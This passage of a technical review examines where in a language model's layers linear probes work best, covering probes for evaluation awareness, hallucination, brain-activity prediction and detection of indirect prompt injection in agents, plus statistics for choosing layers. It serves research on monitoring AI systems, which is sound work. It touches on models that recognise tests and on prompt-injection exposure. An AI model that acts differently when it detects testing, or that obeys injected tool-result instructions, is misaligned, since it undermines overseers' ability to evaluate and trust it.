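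The other check changes the test questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) contains a set of prompts designed to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The set includes test questions in a benchmark's rigid layout, everyday requests in the same layout, and both kinds in free-form language. Nayan and colleagues scored ten Gemma models on these prompts, using the directions they had already built from question pairs. The table shows the best layers for the six Gemma 3 models, counted from 1, with relative depths in brackets.

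| Gemma 3 model | Layers | On the Situational Awareness Dataset | On Devbunova's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 26 | 17 (0.65) | 16 (0.62) |
| 4B base | 34 | 33 (0.97) | 3 (0.09) |
| 12B base | 48 | 47 (0.98) | 3 (0.06) |
| 1B instruct | 26 | 12 (0.46) | 9 (0.35) |
| 4B instruct | 34 | 14 (0.41) | 34 (1.00) |
| 12B instruct | 48 | 17 (0.35) | 48 (1.00) |

On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the best depth rises with size in the base models and falls in the instruction-trained ones. Both trends reverse on Devbunova's prompts, so anyone using only one test set could have reported a clear effect of size that the other contradicts. Of the four Gemma 2 models, two kept the same best layer and two moved by eight or nine layers.

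The peaks are not pure noise, though, because when Nayan and colleagues reworded the prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset or added instructions to them, the best layer moved by at most two layers in all ten Gemma models. Something about those questions consistently makes certain layers work best, but the same layers don't work best for other questions about the same attribute.

The instructions around the question pairs can also change the best layer. An undated blog post, *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, compared prompts with and without an instruction to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. Adding the instruction while building the direction moved the best layer of Gemma 3 4B from the first layer to late in the model. The instruction raised the AUROC for this model but lowered it for Gemma 3 1B. According to the post, Nguyen and colleagues gave the instruction only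 when building the direction, while Chaudhary and colleagues also gave it during the test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found a similar lack of transfer in a model made for studying this attribute. One contrastive direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Position in the text also mattered. The probes did best just before the model began to reason, and on some test sets their scores fell to near chance later in the reasoning.

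### Do larger models form the concept sooner?

Manek cautiously suggests that small models rely on surface cues that become linearly separable only after many layers, while large models represent the whole prompt's context more abstractly and do so in early layers. Alternatively, the result may depend on the prompts' wording because of averaging over all tokens. Test questions and everyday requests use different words, and early layers contain the most information about individual words.

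For Qwen2.5 14B, the method itself strongly favours the second explanation. As noted earlier, Manek's stated numbering makes the embedding the best activation in this model. Let e(A) and e(B) be the embeddings of the two answer letters. If k of the 203 evaluation prompts end in A, the other 203 − k end in B, and the deployment prompts have the letters the other way round. The difference between the two averages is

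(2k − 203) / 203 × (e(A) − e(B))

Because 203 is odd, this is never zero. Manek then scales it to length 1, which leaves the difference between the embeddings of two letters, in one order or the other. It contains no information about tests or real use. If w is this direction, the score of a question with tokens t1 to tn is

(w · e(t1) + w · e(t2) + … + w · e(tn)) / n

Each token adds a fixed amount to the probe's score, regardless of context, so the probe is a word count with arbitrary weights. An AUROC of 0.754 then means only that the two kinds of question use different words. If the published layer number is off by one, the activation comes after a single layer, which can do little to build an abstract representation of the prompt's purpose. The same applies to layer 2 of the 32B model.

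This could also explain why an early peak appears in some models and not in others. The sign of the direction depends on whether k is above or below half, and which words score highly depends on each model's embeddings. The same difference in vocabulary could give an AUROC of 0.75 at one model's embedding layer and 0.25 at another's. Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC would then select the embedding layer in the first model but not in the second.

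Chaudhary and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the early peaks in Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B come from something unusual in their training, such as earlier exposure to test questions. Manek checked for memorised questions by giving each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions and comparing its continuation with the real ending. The overlap was low in all eleven models, between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were also harder for the models to predict than similar ones from the same dataset, whereas memorised text should be easier. Simple memorisation is therefore an unlikely cause, although the training data may have included general text about AI testing.

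Devbunova's own experiments show that a probe can easily pick up a prompt's format instead of its purpose. She trained logistic regression probes on the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions as one class and everyday requests as the other. The probe at layer 25 labelled 94.5% of everyday requests as tests when they were put into a benchmark's layout, but it labelled none of the free-form test questions as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal tone without changing the layout had almost no effect. The results were nearly the same at all the layers she reports, from 9 to 32, so probing deeper did not help separate purpose from format in this experiment.

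When Devbunova trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, the probe labelled only 7.2% of the reformatted requests as tests and correctly labelled every free-form test question. This suggests that the model's activations contain some information about purpose. But the free-form test questions all came from one dialogue dataset, and the training and test prompts came from the same sources, so the probe may have learned to identify the sources.

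An easy way to decide between the explanations would be to shuffle the words in every test question and score the probes again. The average score at the embedding cannot change, because it ignores word order. If the AUROC at layer 2 of Qwen2.5 32B barely changes either, the early peak comes from the words themselves rather than their order.

A stronger test would run Devbunova's design on several sizes of one model family. The vocabulary of the classes should match closely enough that a word-only classifier scores near chance, and the test prompts should come from sources absent from the training data. Researchers could then probe every layer twice, once using the average over tokens and once using only the last token. If larger models form the concept sooner, their best layers should still be relatively early in both cases. The early peaks should disappear or move towards the middle if words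 explain them. Nayan and colleagues' results on Devbunova's prompts don't settle this, because the words still differ between classes and neither of the two large Qwen2.5 models was included.

The Llama models offer modest evidence that the best depth moves earlier as models grow. Nayan and colleagues found that probing works best at layers 7, 13 and 13 in the instruction-trained 1B, 3B and 8B models, which are 0.44, 0.46 and 0.41 of the way through the network. Nguyen and colleagues found a best depth of about 0.3 for the 70B model. However, the four models come from three different Llama releases, and the drop depends on the 70B model, which was tested in a separate study.

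### Hallucination probes

In *Detection Without Correction*, the best depth for predicting wrong answers ranges from 0% in Pythia-410M to 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper says this depth varies systematically with scale and architecture. Each model answered 500 trivia questions, and the probes used the activations just before each answer to predict whether it would be right.

| Model | Layers | Best depth | AUROC before the answer | Questions answered correctly |
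|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 12 | 9% | 0.619 | 13% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 45% | 0.481 | 10% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0% | 0.631 | 21% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 47% | 0.663 | 33% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 59% | 0.658 | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 25% | 0.603 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85% | 0.630 | 64% |

Most of these depths are too uncertain to show a trend. The probe on Pythia-160M is below chance, so its best layer has no clear meaning. Even according to the paper, the results for Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B are doubtful. The 0% depth is especially doubtful, because the embedding of the last token can't predict wrong answers if every prompt ends in the same token. Without these three models, only one Pythia model remains.

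The larger of the two GPT-2 models peaks later, the opposite of the shift Manek reports. But GPT-2 Small answered only 66 questions correctly, so there were few examples of one class for training and testing the probe.

The latest peak, at 85% depth, is in the only Qwen model, which is also the only one trained to follow instructions. The paper links the late peak to that training, but the study can't separate its effect from those of Qwen's design and training data, as the paper notes when it compares Qwen2.5-7B with Pythia-6.9B on another measure. The labels also differ between models, as they do in Mrykhin and Malykh's study. These results show that the best depth can vary widely, but not that size is the cause.

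### Predicting brain activity

The strongest evidence that the best layer is earlier in larger models comes from neuroscience. Researchers record the brain activity of people listening to a story, give the same story to a language model, and train a linear regression to predict the recordings from one layer's activations. The regression works like a linear probe with a continuous label. The label reflects whatever the brain is doing with the language, so it mixes many attributes.

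Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, used recordings of ten epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast, made with electrodes placed directly on the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG). They fitted a regression for each of 160 electrodes that responded to language and each layer of models from four families, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. In all four families, the best relative depth fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, though at different rates.

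The GPT-Neo family is the most informative because its models had the same training data. In the 125-million-parameter model, which has 12 layers, predictions were best about three quarters of the way up, around layer 9. In the 20-billion-parameter model, which has 44 layers, most electrodes had their best layer in the first quarter, at layer 11 or earlier. The same-index rule, which failed badly for truth in Qwen2.5, would work well here. The comparison doesn't isolate size completely, because the 20B model also runs attention and the feedforward network in parallel instead of in sequence.

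The best layer also depended on the brain area being predicted, even with the same model, listeners and story. Among electrodes whose best layer was in the first half of the 20B model, the average best depth was 22% for an area involved in processing speech sounds and 37% for part of Broca's area, which is associated with grammar and speech production.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, compared two kinds of brain recording. The first is ECoG from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast, and these data probably overlap with those of Hong and colleagues. The second is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, from three people who each heard about 20 hours of stories. The table gives the best layer for each model, with its relative depth in brackets.

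| Model | Layers | Best layer for fMRI | Best layer for ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 12 | 8 (0.67) | 9 (0.75) |
| OPT 1.3B | 24 | 17 (0.71) | 15 (0.63) |
| OPT 13B | 40 | 29 (0.73) | 24 (0.60) |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 4 (0.33) | 6 (0.50) |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 12 (0.50) | 11 (0.46) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 14 (0.44) | 11 (0.34) |

For ECoG, the best relative depth falls with model size in both families. For fMRI, it rises slightly in OPT and shows no clear trend in Pythia. Both columns use the same models, so the trend must depend on what the regression predicts or how the recording captures it. The difference may be due to timing, since ECoG follows the brain's response to individual words, while an fMRI signal blends several seconds of speech and may be better predicted by features that change more slowly.

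In previous fMRI work, Antonello and Cheng (2024) reported in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that the best layer slowly moves earlier as models get larger and train for longer, but they tested only two model families. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) describe one in which OPT models peaked about three quarters of the way up and LLaMA models peaked earlier. That study attributed the difference to LLaMA's larger training set. The review treats effects of depth as qualitative patterns because the studies differ so much in data and methods.

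Cheng and colleagues use intrinsic dimension to explain which layers work best. This is roughly the number of independent ways a layer's activations vary across texts. This dimension peaks in the middle of the network, where earlier work suggests that models build abstract features of language. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG across the six language models. Next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer.

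If larger models need a smaller share of their layers to build these features, the best relative depth for reading them would fall. This explanation is close to Manek's suggestion about evaluation awareness, but has better evidence. The best layer's number can still rise, as it does for ECoG in OPT, from layer 9 of 12 to layer 24 of 40.

Using a small model's best relative depth in a larger model can give a layer that is too late for one attribute and too early for another, so no single correction to the relative-depth rule can fix both errors. For ECoG, keeping the relative depth of OPT 125M would put the regression at layer 30 of OPT 13B, six layers too late. For truth, keeping the relative depth of any smaller Qwen2.5 model puts the probe too early in the 72B model.

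## What besides model size moves the best layer?

Studies of small and large models also differ in what they probe for, which tokens they take activations from, and how their models were trained. Any of these differences can move the best layer even when model size is fixed, sometimes across most of the network. A difference in the depth of the best layer between two models may therefore not be caused by their sizes.

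In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) varied several of these factors. They probed every layer of 25 models with 66 to 581 million parameters, using 13 datasets, four readouts and two types of probe (logistic regression and a small neural network). They trained each probe three times and averaged the scores. Each combination of model, dataset, readout and probe type gives one curve of scores by layer. Not every combination is possible, so there were 617 curves, with about 14 points each.

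The best layer was in the first third of the network in 183 curves (30%), in the middle third in 140 (23%) and in the final third in 294 (48%). A probe at a fixed depth between one half and four fifths would be far from the best layer in the 30% of curves that peak early. But most of the curves come from encoders, models like BERT that read a text in both directions, and only 48 come from transformers that predict the next token, as today's chat models do. This makes the counts less useful for choosing where to probe a large chat model than for showing that factors besides model size matter.

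### Task and readout

Batra and colleagues give counts by task and counts by readout. They used token averaging only for classification and a readout that pools two sentences only for sentence pairs, so subtraction gives the counts for the combinations below. "One token" means either the last token or the first. In BERT-like models, the first is a special token that summarises the text.

| Task | Readout | Curves | Early | Middle | Late |
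|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | Mean over tokens | 144 | 88 (61%) | 14 (10%) | 42 (29%) |
| Classifying a text | One token | 143 | 33 (23%) | 14 (10%) | 96 (67%) |
| Classifying a pair of sentences | Both sentences pooled | 79 | 18 (23%) | 30 (38%) | 31 (39%) |
| Classifying a pair of sentences | One token | 79 | 3 (4%) | 18 (23%) | 58 (73%) |
| Grading how similar two sentences are | One token | 82 | 11 (13%) | 33 (40%) | 38 (46%) |
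| Multiple-choice questions | One token | 90 | 30 (33%) | 31 (34%) | 29 (32%) |

For classification, the best layer was in the first third of the model 61% of the time when probes used an average over tokens, but only 23% of the time when they used a single token. Model size can't explain the difference, because both figures come from almost exactly the same models, datasets and probes. From the first layer on, an average includes every word that reveals the answer, whereas a single token contains information from other words only after attention has moved it there.

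Probing an average over tokens instead of the last token can move the best layer a lot. In encoder-decoder models trained to represent whole sentences, the median best depth for classification was 0.08 with averaging and 0.83 with the last token. Averaging gave the higher best score in 97% of matched comparisons, so the early peaks don't come from weak probes. Averaging may also have contributed to the early peaks in Manek's study.

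The task matters too, even when the probe always reads one token. The share of late peaks ranges from 73% for sentence pairs to 32% for multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice row is weak evidence, though, because its even split is what chance would produce and the best layer beat the last one by only about 1.2 percentage points on average. In 24 of its 90 curves, the probe also appears to read the first token of a model that processes text from left to right. That token can't take in anything after it, so its vector would contain almost nothing about the question at any layer.

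Neighbouring tokens can also have very different best layers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* uses probes to detect whether the latest tool result an AI agent has read contains hidden instructions. It compares six token positions in Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers). Four of the positions are consecutive tokens around the start of the agent's reply. The table gives the best layer on the training data and on new data from unfamiliar settings, with the AUROC on the new data in brackets.

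| Token | Qwen3-8B, training data | Qwen3-8B, new data | Qwen3.5-9B, training data | Qwen3.5-9B, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reply, token 1 | 4 | 24 (0.980) | 12 | 7 (0.933) |
| Start of reply, token 2 | 19 | 34 (0.976) | 6 | 2 (0.926) |
| Start of reply, token 3 | 4 | 33 (0.973) | 1 | 14 (0.925) |
| Start of reply, token 4 | 4 | 31 (0.976) | 2 | 7 (0.944) |
| After the reasoning | 21 | 18 (0.935) | 1 | 7 (0.837) |
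| After the tool call | 22 | 9 (0.794) | 15 | 1 (0.712) |

Moving the probe from token 1 to token 2 in Qwen3-8B shifts the best layer on new data from 24 to 34. The two AUROCs are almost equal, which suggests that many layers work about equally well and tiny differences determine which one scores highest.

Changing the definition of a positive example moved the best layer even further in Qwen3-8B. The best layer was 34 when a positive example was a turn right after a tool result with hidden instructions, and 11 when it was any turn after such instructions had appeared in the conversation. Both definitions concern the same attack in the same transcripts, and many people would give the two probes the same name.

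For single words, the surrounding text also affects which layer is best. Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word at the end of a fixed question about its meaning, and as an average over 50 web sentences containing it. Scores for the word alone peaked at later layers and varied more from layer to layer than scores from the two methods with context. Changing the method altered the results about as much as changing the model, so two studies could disagree about where a model represents a word's meaning simply because only one of them used sentences.

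### Probe type

Batra and colleagues studied 617 curves, 310 from linear probes and 307 from nonlinear ones. They broke down the peaks by task and readout but not by probe type, so the counts don't show whether a nonlinear probe has a different best layer.

Some evidence suggests that the type of probe affects how performance changes across layers. Li and Subramani found that accuracy on dictionary forms fell less in later layers with a small neural network than with a linear classifier. In the prompt-injection study, however, linear probes varied less. Across layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B, their AUROC ranged from 0.948 to 0.972, compared with 0.892 to 0.947 for a small neural network and 0.810 to 0.955 for a neural network with shortcut connections. Four layers are too few to locate a peak, but these results show that the choice of layer can matter more for one probe than for another.

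When the researchers trained probes for 1, 3, 5 and 10 passes through the data, the best layer stayed the same in several models but moved in others. Odonnat and colleagues found that where researchers read the activations within a layer also matters.

### Model family

The best depth differed by model family even in Odonnat and colleagues' well-matched comparison, where it was greater in Qwen3 than in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. It varied much more among the eight models in the prompt-injection study.

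| Model | Parameters | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.29 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.94 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.06 | 0.934 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.83 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.28 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.88 | 0.951 |
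| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.49 | 0.948 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.99 | 0.960 |

These depths don't follow model size. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B come from the same developer and are almost the same size, but the best layer is near the end in one and near the start in the other. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest and largest models have nearly the same best depth, while the best depth in the middle-sized model is much earlier.

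The range of layers where a probe works well also varies in width between models. At the four tokens around the start of the reply, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.03 to 0.04 below the best layer's in Qwen3-8B, and 0.09 to 0.21 below in Qwen3.5-9B. A probe at an arbitrary depth would therefore usually work well in Qwen3-8B but could work poorly in Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers argue against using one relative depth for all models because both the location of the peak and the width of the range differ so much.

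These results are a good reason not to rely on a fixed depth for this attribute, but they don't isolate the effect of model family. Each model's probe used transcripts of that model's own runs, so the texts differed. The models also mark the start of a reply with different tokens, so the probes read different tokens. The results for neighbouring tokens show that this difference alone can move the best layer a long way.

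Batra and colleagues compare training methods more closely. When averaging over tokens on classification tasks, they found that every curve peaked in the first third of the layers for models trained to restore missing stretches of text, with a median peak depth of 0.08. For models trained to restore single missing tokens, 54% of the curves peaked that early, and the median peak depth was 0.32. All of these models have fewer than 600 million parameters.

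Their overall medians by model family are 0.54 for models that predict the next token and 0.73 for encoders. These are harder to interpret because the next-token models were evaluated only on the multiple-choice tests.

### Post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It usually trains the model first on example dialogues and then on preferences between answers. To test whether this moves the best layer, researchers have to sweep the layers of both versions with the same texts and readout. Few have done so, and their results disagree.

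*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that the best layer was almost the same in the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. The probes identify who is supposed to act in a sentence, which is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". For "told" sentences, the best layer was 18 in the base model and 16 in the instruction-trained one. For "promised" sentences, it was 18 and 19, although the best probe in the instruction-trained model read different tokens. With only 48 sentences, shifts of one or two layers could easily be chance.

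The differences in the prompt-injection study are far larger. The best layer was 20 in the base versions of both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, but 34 in the post-trained Qwen3-8B and 2 in the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers gave the base models plain text and the post-trained models their usual chat markers, so the probe read a different token in each version. This change in format alone could account for much of the shift.

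Nayan and colleagues also found mixed results for evaluation awareness in Gemma 3, where the apparent effect of post-training on the best layer depended on the test questions. The instruction-trained version had an earlier best layer than the base version in all three sizes on the Situational Awareness Dataset, but a much later one in the 4B and 12B models on Devbunova's prompts.

*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that the best layer shifted later in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also handles images and video. Both versions received the same instruction. But the probes predicted brain activity, so the result may not apply to a probe that detects a single concept.

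The token position that a probe reads may also determine whether researchers see an effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on six base models and their post-trained versions to distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI. Post-training changed the accuracy of probes on the text's tokens little, but often lowered the accuracy of probes at the position where the model gives its answer. Laubrock also copied activations between versions of two models. From the middle layers on, copying activations from positions after the text carried over the change in the model's answers, but copying those from the text itself did not. A layer sweep at the answer position could therefore show an effect of post-training that a layer sweep on the text's tokens would miss.

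The attribute being probed could matter as well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for truthfulness is very similar in base and post-trained models, but the direction for refusal is not. If a direction barely changes, its best layer may be less likely to move.

It is still an open question whether post-training moves the best layer for a safety attribute when the format and readout stay the same. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could already separate tests from real use in the base versions of two Olmo 3 models, and they scored better after the models were trained on example dialogues. That improvement doesn't show that the best layer moved, because the same layer could have been best before and after.

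### Distribution shift

Probes often have to work on texts unlike their training data, and the best layer for those texts may be different. At the four tokens around the start of the reply in Qwen3-8B, the best layer was 4 or 19 on the training data and between 24 and 34 on transcripts with unfamiliar tasks, attacks and instructions. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best layer on the unfamiliar transcripts was later at three of the six positions and earlier at the other three.

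These comparisons mix the effects of distribution shift and overfitting, because a probe can score well on its training data by memorising details. To separate the two, researchers would need a third test on new transcripts from the same settings as the training data.

Odonnat and colleagues ran a cleaner test on image models. They trained probes on the ordinary photos of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and tested them on photos with blur, snow, noise or altered contrast, at three levels of severity. The best layer moved earlier as the damage got worse. In Qwen3-8B, the best layer moved later at the start of the reply, so there is no general rule for correcting a layer choice for distribution shift. Small changes, such as Nayan and colleagues' rewording of their test questions, may not need a correction.

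### Separating size from the other factors

Researchers can attribute a difference in the best layer's depth to model size only if little else differs. The models should come from one family, share a training method, and be either all base models or all post-trained in the same way. They should get the same texts in the same format, and the probes should read the same token or the same average over tokens. The probes should also be of the same type and trained on the same amount of data, with the same difference between training and test texts.

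Labels need care, because labelling each model's own answers or transcripts gives the models different examples. Even identical labels don't guarantee that the probes detect the same thing. Lu and colleagues retrained their probes without any sentences that used a particular verb, then tested them on those sentences. For the "promised" type, accuracy in Qwen3-14B stayed above 0.9 from layer 12 to layer 25 of 40. In all six smaller models, it fell by at least 0.30 at the layer that had been best. The smaller models' probes had relied mainly on which verb appeared, while the larger model's probe had detected the relation between the people, so comparing their best layers would mean comparing two different attributes.

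Wu and Wei's truth sweep meets most of these conditions, and its best depths differ by up to 0.16. Moving the prompt-injection probe by one token in Qwen3-8B shifted the best depth by more than that, 0.28. This suggests repeating a sweep at a neighbouring token and on a second dataset before attributing a difference to model size. If the order of the models changes, as it did for evaluation awareness in Gemma 3, size alone can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't prove that the differences in Wu and Wei's sweep are accidental, because it involves two different attributes and Qwen3-8B's scores are unusually flat.

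## How certain is a measured best layer?

A layer sweep always produces a best layer, even when many layers work equally well. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes to predict whether a 36-layer Qwen3 model would solve a programming task. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Di Cicco split the 444 tasks at random into training and test sets 50 times. For each split, he chose the layer by cross-validation within the training set (training on part of it and scoring on the rest, in rotation). The table gives each layer's cross-validated AUROC, from a separate run of 50 splits, and how many times the procedure chose that layer.

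| Layer | AUROC | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.877 | 13 |
| 30 | 0.878 | 16 |
| 31 | 0.876 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.876 | 3 |
| 33 | 0.877 | 8 |
| 34 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 35 | 0.873 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.873 | 2 |

The best and worst of these layers differ by only 0.005, and the procedure chose each of them at least twice. Someone who ran a single split could have reported layer 29, 30 or 33 as best, and probes trained at any of the three would have been equally good. When scores are this close, a little noise can move the maximum by several layers with almost no loss in score.

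The table also covers only layers 29 to 36, which Di Cicco chose because Alain and Bengio had found that classes become easier to separate with depth in image networks. The maximum is at the second layer of that range, so an untested earlier layer could be better. When the best layer is near the edge of the tested range, researchers should widen the sweep.

### The noise in one score

A standard formula, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, estimates how much an AUROC would vary between random test sets. For an AUROC of A, measured on n1 positive and n0 negative items, the standard error is the square root of

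[A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n1 × n0)

where Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A). Q1 approximates the probability that two random positive items both score above one negative item, and Q2 the probability that one positive item scores above two negative ones.

Manek's probe for evaluation awareness had an AUROC of 0.730 at its best layer in Qwen2.5 32B, on 200 questions of each kind. Here Q1 is 0.575 and Q2 is 0.616, so the expression comes to

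[0.197 + 199 × 0.042 + 199 × 0.083] / 40,000 = 0.00063

Its square root is 0.025. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.68 to 0.78.

Di Cicco's probe had an average test AUROC of 0.881, with a published 95% interval of plus or minus 0.008. That interval describes the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. The model solved 178 of them and failed 266. For those counts, the formula gives a standard error of 0.018, so another 444 tasks could easily produce an AUROC 0.03 higher or lower.

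Even this can be too optimistic, because the formula treats items as independent. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used it in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* for a layer sweep on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers. They warn that the intervals are too narrow because the answers come in groups of about seven per question.

### Comparing layers on the same items

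A sweep scores every layer on the same items, which makes layers easier to compare than these wide intervals suggest. If the test set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together. When two layers each have a standard error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between them is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

For σ = 0.025, the standard error of the difference is 0.035 if the errors are independent and 0.011 if their correlation is 0.9. A gap of 0.03 between two layers would be weak evidence of a real difference in the first case but good evidence in the second.

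Researchers don't need to know the correlation in advance, because a paired bootstrap accounts for it:

1. Save every layer's probe score for every test item.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size from these items, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate every layer's AUROC on this one draw, and note which layer is highest.
4. Repeat the draw a thousand times or more.

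The middle 95% of a layer's AUROCs across draws gives an interval for its score. The middle 95% of the differences between two layers shows whether one is reliably better. The highest-scoring layers from each draw give a range for the best layer. If the middle 95% of these fall between layers 41 and 58, the result is "layer 50, with a range of 41 to 58".

Sadeghi and Becker did not store scores for individual items in their sweep on truthfulness and sentiment, so they could only check whether the separate intervals of two layers overlapped. The intervals overlapped in every case, but two layers with overlapping intervals can still differ reliably on the same items.

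If items come in groups, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of models that use software tools, resampled whole families of related scenarios. In one comparison, 3,491 of the 10,000 bootstrap samples contained only one of the two classes, so the probe's score was undefined for them. That is about the share we would expect if all the examples of one class came from a single family. Such a dataset has far less information about the best layer than the same number of independent items would.

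### A range for the best layer

A plateau makes the range wide even with a good test set. Suppose the true AUROC peaks at layer 56 of an 80-layer model and falls along a parabola, so that it is 0.01 lower ten layers to either side. If the standard error of a difference is 0.011, as above, every layer from 46 to 66 is within one standard error of the best. Those layers have relative depths from 0.58 to 0.83, a range that includes most of the fractions people recommend.

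Adding more items narrows the range slowly, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak. Four times as many items would halve the standard error but narrow the range only from ten layers on each side to seven. Halving the range would take about 16 times as many items. In a deeper model, a plateau that covers the same fraction of the depth contains more layers.

The bootstrap range can be too narrow because a layer that scored well by chance on the original items tends to score well in the new draws too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same problem in picking the best of 100 training runs that differ only in their random seed. An ordinary bootstrap kept selecting the same run, which made its intervals misleadingly narrow. The researchers corrected for this by adding a little random variation to the scores in each draw.

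Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, give a method for building a set of candidates that, with enough data, is proven to include any truly best candidate with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee holds for any number of candidates, even if some are tied or strongly correlated, all of which matters in a layer sweep. For each layer r, the method splits the items in half, uses one half to find the strongest rival to r, and uses the other half to test whether r is worse than that rival. Layer r stays in the set unless the test shows that it is worse.

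As an example, take 400 pairs of one true and one false statement, and count an error whenever a probe gives the false statement the higher score. On the first 200 pairs, layer 52 turns out to be the strongest rival to layer 40. On the other 200, layer 40 alone makes an error on 12 pairs and layer 52 alone on 4. The average difference is 8/200 = 0.04, and its standard deviation across pairs is 0.28. The test statistic is

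√200 × 0.04 / 0.28 = 2.02

This exceeds the threshold of 1.645 for a 95% set, so layer 40 is excluded from the set. The method works with averages over items, so it applies directly to errors on pairs like these but not to AUROC, which compares every positive item with every negative one.

All of these calculations keep the trained probes fixed. A new training set would also change the scores, so estimating the full uncertainty requires retraining the probes on different samples, as Di Cicco did.

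### Selection optimism

The best layer's score tends to be too high if the same data is used to select the layer and to score it. If all layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of 24 scores will be 1.95 standard errors too high on average, and the highest of 80 will be 2.43 too high. With a standard error of 0.025, those biases are 0.049 and 0.061. Errors in a real sweep are strongly correlated, which reduces the bias. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.015 for 24 layers and 0.019 for 80, so having more layers to choose from makes little difference.

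*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) is an extreme case, although it selected a direction instead of a layer. It used 16 pairs of prompts to find the direction that best separated harmful from harmless content, then measured the separation on the same pairs. For one Llama model, the reported separation was 8.37 standard deviations, which is above its own 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

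The usual remedy is held-out layer selection, in which one part of the data is used to choose the layer and another to score it. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Character Information in Language Models* for probes that predict facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They probed twelve evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven tasks. For each task, they split the examples into three folds, with no word in more than one fold, and trained each probe on two folds and scored it on the third. For each fold in turn, they then chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds and recorded that layer's accuracy on the remaining fold. The final score is the average of these three accuracies.

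Selection optimism, the difference between this score and the highest average accuracy of any layer, ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks. Its correlation with model depth ranged from −0.57 to +0.48 and was mostly negative, so deeper models did not consistently gain more from picking the best layer. Before looking at the results, Acharya and colleagues had decided to revise their earlier findings if optimism exceeded 0.03 and its correlation with depth exceeded 0.5, but neither did.

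This is reassuring about optimism of this size, but less so about how depth affects it. Every model had twelve candidate layers regardless of depth, so the check can't show whether sweeping all 80 layers of one model inflates the score more than sweeping all 24 of another. As Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, the selection also wasn't fully separate from the test, because the probes used to choose the layer were trained partly on data from the test fold. Di Cicco's procedure avoids this by choosing the layer entirely within the training set.

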